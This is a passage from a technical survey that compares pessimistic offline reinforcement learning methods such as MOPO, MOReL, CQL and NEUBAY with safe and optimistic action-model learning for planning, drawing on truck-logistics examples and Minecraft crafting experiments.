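Yu and colleagues' proof can be extended to show how much damage this does. Let X(π) be the discounted sum, along π's path in the model, of the amounts by which the true error exceeds u. Then

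J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π) − λ · (X(π̂) + X(π)).

Overconfidence does no harm in places that neither policy visits. But the optimizer tends to choose policies that visit places where the model predicts high rewards and u is too small, so X(π̂) may be large even if u is valid almost everywhere. Yu and colleagues warn that, without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in situations it has not encountered.

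*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure of earlier uncertainty-based methods to poor uncertainty estimates, and finds that an ensemble alone does not produce good enough ones. Its method also trains an ensemble, but at first keeps the policy close to the recorded actions so that the networks can learn the data well before the policy starts to exploit them, then gradually removes this restriction. The method reached state-of-the-art scores for its time, but a good score does not prove that u exceeds the error everywhere.

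### Models that are right only in places

Sometimes no model in the assumed class is accurate everywhere. Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* that a model only has to be accurate for the states and actions that the policy under consideration visits.

In one example, learning a model first and planning afterwards fails even with unlimited data on every state and action. With ten actions, the task amounts to choosing one of ten rooms and then pressing one of ten buttons. In each room, only the button with the room's number leads to a reward. Every model in the class assumes that a given button works equally well in all rooms. A planner using such a model therefore rates all rooms equally and would press the same button in each, so with random tie-breaking it succeeds one time in ten. For γ = 0.99, it loses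 88 of a possible 98 units of return.

However, some model in the class is exactly right along the whole path of the policy that enters room 3 and presses button 3. Dong and colleagues therefore search over pairs of a model and a policy. For each pair, they take the return that the model predicts and subtract penalties for the model's errors on the policy's path and for the time the policy spends where data are scarce. They choose the policy from the pair with the highest result.

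This guarantee depends on the model's average error along one policy's path rather than its worst error anywhere. For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, however, the theorem multiplies this average error by 6 million, while the largest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore vacuous if the average error exceeds about 1 in 60,000. The method must also compare every candidate policy with every candidate model, which is practical only for small sets.

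The safe truck model can be locally right in the same sense. In the earlier case where the true precondition for driving is that the package is at A or at B, plans that never drive with the package at C still work. A cautious user could ask the planner to prefer state-action pairs that appear in the logs. If the logs are correct and complete and actions are deterministic, those pairs are safe regardless of the language needed to express the true preconditions.

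### Using the same log for a new goal

A safe action model works for any goal the language can express. The planner can use it for a new goal without further training, and safety still holds. Mordoch and colleagues present this as an advantage over standard reinforcement learning, which trains a policy for one reward function.

Juba and Stern make two objections to offline reinforcement learning. They call a penalty for uncertainty "not a good match" for goals that a plan either reaches or fails to reach. They also ask how and when anyone could guarantee that a model will transfer to other goals.

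The first objection holds for penalties that add up over time. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the only route takes 100 steps. At each step, the learner cannot rule out a 2% chance of failure. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.02 per step adds up to 2, so the route has a penalized return of −1 and the agent would stand still. SAM+ instead multiplies the probabilities, which guarantees a success rate of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so it would attempt the route. But not every pessimistic method has this problem. In the truck example, MOReL's HALT state, with no extra penalty, led to the same plan as the safe planner.

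Juba and Stern also note that many theoretical results in reinforcement learning assume linear rewards or values, which do not suit goals with several conditions. One such goal is "package 1 at C and package 2 at C". A linear function of the two facts that is 0 when neither or only one holds must also be 0 when both hold, so it cannot reward success. Adding a feature for the combination fixes this for one goal. But covering every possible combination of 30 facts would take about a billion features, and Jin and colleagues' bound grows with the number of features.

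MOPO's theorem partly covers transfer to a task with a new reward. The dynamics model and its error estimate u do not depend on the reward, so the same bound applies once λ is adjusted to the new reward scale. The guarantee is useful if some good policy for the new task stays where u is small, but nobody knows in advance whether such a policy exists. The learner also still has to train a new policy for the task.

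Yu and colleagues tested transfer on the jumping and angled-running tasks also used in the comparison with COMBO. MOPO's average return was more than twice that of the best logged run on the jumping task and 9% higher on the angled-running task. Without the penalty, the return fell by about a quarter on the jumping task and from 2,531 to 14 on the angled-running task. The tests show that a penalized model can transfer to a new goal, though both new tasks involved running and the logs contained a wide range of behaviour.

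The work on the survival instinct points to another way of reaching a goal, one that hardly uses the reward. Li and colleagues trained Jin and colleagues' algorithm in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. It learned the same policy with each of three kinds of wrong reward (zero, random and reversed), and that policy reached the key, while imitating the log failed. In the data, runs ended early if they touched lava but could continue indefinitely at the key. Because the algorithm assumes the worst about what happens after a record ends, it preferred the longest runs, which were the successful ones.

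Li and colleagues call data positively biased when any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner trained on such data comes close to the best policy even when the recorded rewards are wrong.

The same effect appeared on 15 robot-arm tasks tested with goals absent from the data. Two provably pessimistic methods trained on wrong rewards generally did as well as imitation or better. The effect largely disappeared where the data had no such bias. In HalfCheetah, for example, every run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. Policies trained there on wrong rewards were mostly at best about as good as the recorded behaviour or an imitation of it.

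This answers Juba and Stern's first objection better than their second. Pessimism can help an agent reach a goal when the data favour reaching it, but if the agent still succeeds with the reward reversed, its behaviour depends more on the data than on the reward. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour behaviour the user does not want, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

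A safe planner follows its instructions more literally. If a user mistakenly enters "package at B" instead of "package at C", any plan the planner finds will leave the package at B.

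## What caution costs, and what the experiments show

A planner with a safe action model may find no plan for a solvable problem, or only a longer plan than necessary. For example, it may send a truck the long way from A to C because no log includes a trip on the direct road. A pessimistic policy always selects an action, but it may earn a lower return than it could have, because it keeps to behaviour that the log supports even when something better is available. Users get no warning of this lower return, whereas they notice a missing plan and can ask a person to take over.

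### What the safe planner misses

Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, measured this drawback for symbolic models. Their agent, NOAM, uses the same experience to learn the safe numeric model described earlier and an optimistic one, which permits an action unless recorded failures provide evidence against it. After 80 training problems, the team tested both models with the same planners on new problems, all solvable. The table gives the results as percentages of the test problems.

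| Domain | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan | Safe: out of time | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: out of time | Optimistic: plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 5 |
| Pogo stick | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
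| Sailing | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Sword | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 |

On average, the safe model solved 71% of the problems and the optimistic model solved 80%, but the optimistic model produced failing plans for 12%. About two thirds of the problems the safe model failed to solve were timeouts. Safe models can be very large, because a convex hull with many corners takes many inequalities to describe. *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern) reports an average of 3,307 numeric preconditions in the safe model of Satellite. A timeout doesn't show whether the model allowed a plan, so some of the timeouts may have occurred because the model forbade necessary actions, not because planning was slow.

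Whether the safe or the optimistic model is better depends on how bad a failed plan is. For every hundred problems in Depots, the optimistic model solved 23 more than the safe model and produced one failed plan, so it is preferable unless one failure outweighs 23 successes. The break-even point in Satellite is nearly the same. The optimistic model never failed in Driverlog, while on the pogo-stick task the safe model solved more problems and had no failures.

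In the sword task, the extra preconditions prevented wrong predictions. Crafting sticks adds four to the inventory, but in training the agent only crafted them when it had none. Both models therefore learned that crafting sets the number of sticks to four. The safe model also kept the precondition "no sticks", so its prediction was always right. The optimistic model dropped the precondition and predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had sticks.

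### The Minecraft comparison

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (Benyamin, Mordoch et al., 2025) reports the closest direct comparison with reinforcement learning, using two crafting tasks in the video game Minecraft. The first task is to make a wooden sword, for which the agent has to collect wood and turn it into planks, sticks and then the sword. The second task is to make a pogo stick, which also requires a tree tap and a sack of rubber. Crafting is irreversible and wood is limited, so an agent that turns all its planks into sticks may be unable to finish.

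For each of three map sizes, the team generated 1,000 pogo-stick problems and 200 sword problems. They trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest, repeating this over five folds. A planner with a handwritten model supplied the demonstrations. From these, the safe numeric learner built its own model for the same planner to use. The team compared it with four other methods:

- Behavioural cloning learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
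- GAIL trains a policy until a second network cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's.
- DQN is Q-learning with a deep neural network, here trained offline with a reward of 1 at the goal.
- QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of returns.

A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 32 steps. The table shows success rates on the pogo-stick task, with the averages weighted by the number of problems of each length.

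| Map | Safe model, all problems | Cloning, all problems | Safe model, 12 or more steps | Cloning, 12 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 10×10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 15×15 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

Cloning did well on easy problems, solving every two-step sword problem on every map. It also learned the sword task faster than the safe model. With only 40 demonstrations, its success rate passed 0.8 on all map sizes, while the safe model's did not. By 100 demonstrations the safe model had caught up, and on larger maps it was ahead. The safe model also did better on the longest sword problems, by 0.80 to 0.20 on the largest map, but there were only eight of them.

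A safe model learned on 6×6 maps also did nearly as well on larger maps as one trained on those maps, because its lifted actions apply to any number of map cells. The cloning network has a fixed input size, so the team had to train it separately for each map size.

GAIL, DQN and QR-DQN solved nothing, despite extensive tuning. None of the three is pessimistic, and the study did not test MOPO, MOReL or CQL, which are. On a 15×15 map the pogo-stick task has 231 actions per state, and DQN bootstraps from the action it rates highest, which the log will often not contain. CQL was designed to prevent the overestimates this can cause. But Benyamin and colleagues report that DQN and QR-DQN also failed when they could interact with the game and correct their overestimates, so pessimism might not have been enough for DQN to succeed. The main obstacle may have been something else, perhaps the rarity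 of the reward.

The group's later papers do not fill the gap. Mordoch and colleagues compare NOAM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by interaction, and Watted and colleagues compare their learner with PlanMiner.

### What a fair test would need

Unlike cloning, the safe model used a lifted language, searched for a plan, and was cautious. A fair test would vary these three things separately. For the symbolic models, it would compare the safe model with an optimistic one, using the same planner for both. For the neural methods, it would compare MOPO and MOReL with and without their safeguards, and CQL with DQN. Because the crafting world is deterministic and has a finite list of actions, the same kind of tree search could also plan with MOReL's neural model. If adding this search closed the gap on maps of a fixed size, the advantage in the 2025 study came mainly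 from search. If a gap appeared only on larger maps, that would point to the lifted language.

All methods should get the same logs, and the logs should vary in quality. A log of only expert successes suits cloning and safe learning, but it gives a neural dynamics model no examples of impossible actions. Some logs should therefore come from unskilled players and include failed attempts.

A pessimistic policy could decline a problem when its estimated value for the starting state is below a set threshold, as a counterpart to the planner's "no plan". Researchers would then count the problems each method solved, declined and failed, and compare the methods at equal failure rates. Careful methods rarely fail, so the test needs many problems. Even if a method has no failures in 1,000 independent problems, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

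The researchers should not tune λ, α or a threshold by running policies on the test task, but they could choose these settings on the sword task and keep them for the pogo stick. Finally, one version of the game should break the safe learner's assumptions, for example by making crafting fail at random or by recording some inventories wrongly. The 2025 experiment used a world that suited those assumptions, since the demonstrator's own model was written in the same planning language.

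### Assuming the best and learning from failure

Optimistic guesses suit a learner that can tolerate mistakes. *RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm by Sreedharan and Katz that starts from the most optimistic model possible, in which every action is always applicable and makes every fact true. Its early plans rarely work, but executing them improves the model and trains a policy. The process is guaranteed to end with a policy that reaches the goal.

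A single failure can identify a precondition when combined with a success. Suppose the truck tries to load at B while standing at A, with the package at B, and fails. At least one of the facts that were false then must be a precondition. There were five, but in the first log, loading at B succeeded while four of them were false. The remaining fact, "truck at B", must therefore be a precondition. The safe learner already required it before seeing any failure.

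The number of failures an optimistic learner needs depends on how many preconditions each action has. *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) shows that actions in the standard planning language cannot in general be learned efficiently from raw experience, but can be if their preconditions are small. Mehta (2011) restates the positive result, that the number of wrong plan predictions grows at most polynomially when the number of preconditions per action is constant.

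A combination lock that opens only when 30 switches are in the right positions has about a billion combinations, and a failed attempt rules out only one. If at most two switches matter, there are only 1,801 possible preconditions. An optimistic learner attempts the action only when at least one remaining candidate allows it. Each failure eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner fails at most 1,800 times. That many failures may be acceptable for requests to a web service, but not for a surgical robot.

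### Averaging over the plausible models

A learner can also maximize the average return over plausible models, rather than the lowest or the highest, as NEUBAY does in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. NEUBAY's policy takes the history of the current run as input, so it can infer which model fits and adapt.

The paper illustrates the idea with two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The log contains only pulls of arm 0, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of reward models trained on this log is about ten times as uncertain about arm 1. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the cautious agent pulls arm 0 every time, however good arm 1 is. The averaging agent tries arm 1 briefly and then commits to the arm that looks better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if arm 1 is worse than arm 0, and much better if arm 1 is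 better.

Suppose that arm 1 pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and that the agent tries it ten times before deciding. The agent can expect about 90 payouts in the good case and 46 in the bad one, an average of 68, while the cautious agent expects 50. The gain comes from remembering the results of those ten tries, since an agent that had to choose one arm in advance would average 50 with either.

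Now suppose that a bad arm 1 ends the run at the first pull, with no payout. Trying arm 1 is then worth either 90 or 0, an average of 45, so the averaging agent also stays with arm 0. But if the agent gave the good case a probability of 60%, it would expect 54 and try arm 1, despite a 40% chance of ending the run with no payout. Whether the averaging agent takes the risk therefore depends on the probabilities it starts with, and the log contains no data for checking them.

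On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY had the best average result so far on seven, although only three of those leads were statistically significant. In all four groups of tasks, its average was below that of the best conservative method:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
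| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best method that uses a dynamics model.)

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. This roughly fits the slot-machine example, where the log contained only a mediocre option and there was much to gain from trying another.

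Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a cleaner test, because everything else stays the same. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a light penalty made almost no difference to the average, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, even the lightest penalty cut the average on the four tasks with non-zero scores from 43.2 to 5.0. The best method there, LEQ, is also conservative but applies its pessimism to the value estimates, which suggests that the form of caution can matter as much as the amount.

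Memory mattered less on the running tasks than one would expect from the slot machines. Without it, the D4RL average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose slightly. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where the score without it was 1.3.

These benchmarks probably understate the value of caution. A simulated robot that falls over loses points but does not break, and the researchers tuned two settings for each dataset in the true environment. The paper suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

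### Inventing failures from successful logs

Even for quantities such as fuel, recorded failures cannot make a safe model less strict. Suppose that driving succeeded with 20 and 50 litres of fuel and failed with 5. The true minimum could be anywhere above 5 and up to 20, so the safe learner must still require 20. Mordoch and colleagues prove this for all preconditions made up of linear inequalities, using the same reasoning about consistent models as in the case without numbers.

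A more permissive model therefore has to rely on guesses. Watted and colleagues use only successful logs and guess where failures would have occurred. They then fit straight boundaries between the successes and these invented failures, and use the boundaries as preconditions. They tried two ways of guessing:

- **Expanding the hull.** The learner enlarges the convex hull by a chosen percentage and places failures on its new surface. With successes at 20 and 50 litres and an expansion of 10%, it would place them at 18.5 and 51.5.
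- **Using the actions not taken.** The learner assumes that an action would have failed wherever the demonstrator did something else, unless that state lies inside the hull. If the truck was being loaded with 15 litres in the tank, the learner concludes that 15 is too little for driving, although the demonstrator may simply have wanted to load.

To limit the damage from bad guesses, a hybrid planner tries the safe model first and uses the relaxed one only if it finds no plan. Averaged over eight domains with 50 logs each, the results were:

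| Planner | Problems solved | Plans that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 58% | 1.6% |
| Hybrid, hull expanded by 1% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Hybrid, actions not taken | 78% | 9.4% |

All of the safe model's failures came from one domain, where small rounding errors in the planner added up. The 1% expansion seems worthwhile, since in Rovers it raised the share of problems solved from 49% to 81% with no failed plans. However, the relaxed models also drop all preconditions of the form "package not at C", so the new boundaries may not be the only cause of the improvement.

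The safety guarantee still covers plans from the safe model, and a user can see which model produced a plan. The other plans can be judged only by past results, which vary widely. When the hybrid used the second way of guessing, its plans failed on a third of the Satellite problems. PlanMiner, which also has no guarantee, solved 91% of the Satellite problems with no failed plans, but all its plans failed in Sailing.

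### Letting the agent collect its own data

NOAM, the agent with two models, gathers data by acting. It tries to plan with the safe model, then with the optimistic one, and explores if both fail. These models correspond to the two ends of Aineto and Scala's set of consistent models, and NOAM mainly explores actions whose outcome the two models leave open. In the fuel example, trying to drive with 10 litres would be informative, but trying with 3 would not, because if 3 and 20 were both enough, 5 would have been enough too, but it was not.

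NOAM's safe model solved 81% of the pogo-stick problems, while PPO solved 1% after training under the same limits. But caution slows learning. A plan from the safe model contains only actions the agent already understands, so executing it adds no new information about them. In Rovers and Satellite, a version of NOAM without the safe model solved more problems during training.

RAMP explores with reinforcement learning. When the safe model yields a plan, the agent executes it; otherwise, PPO chooses the actions. The resulting runs improve the safe model, and the planner's successful runs help train PPO. In the 2025 Minecraft study, an early version of RAMP solved 84% of the pogo-stick problems on the largest maps, compared with 68% for PPO alone.

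In the 2026 experiments on small problems in Depot, a warehouse domain, the safe model permitted only 13% of the possible actions in a test set, but the planner still solved 996 of 1,000 training episodes with it. Such a narrow model was enough because the episodes drew on only 50 different problems, all with the same goal. On the largest pogo-stick maps, the planner ran out of time in 282 of 300 episodes, and RAMP had no clear advantage over PPO.

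Both agents give up safety while they learn. NOAM may make up to 50,000 failed attempts when it explores on a single problem. RAMP avoids repeating an action that has already failed in the same state, but it has to fail once first. In these experiments an impossible action leaves the state unchanged, so a failure only wastes time, whereas a real robot might drop the package.

A learner can collect data without this risk by asking for help. Walsh and Littman show that learning is efficient even with large preconditions if a teacher supplies solutions on demand. A safe learner could ask for a demonstration whenever its planner proves that the model contains no plan. The demonstration must then include a step that the model forbids, so it either introduces a new action or removes an unnecessary precondition. In the truck world this can happen at most 18 times, after which the planner can solve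 every solvable problem. The agent never has to try an unproven action, but someone who can solve the problem safely has to be available.
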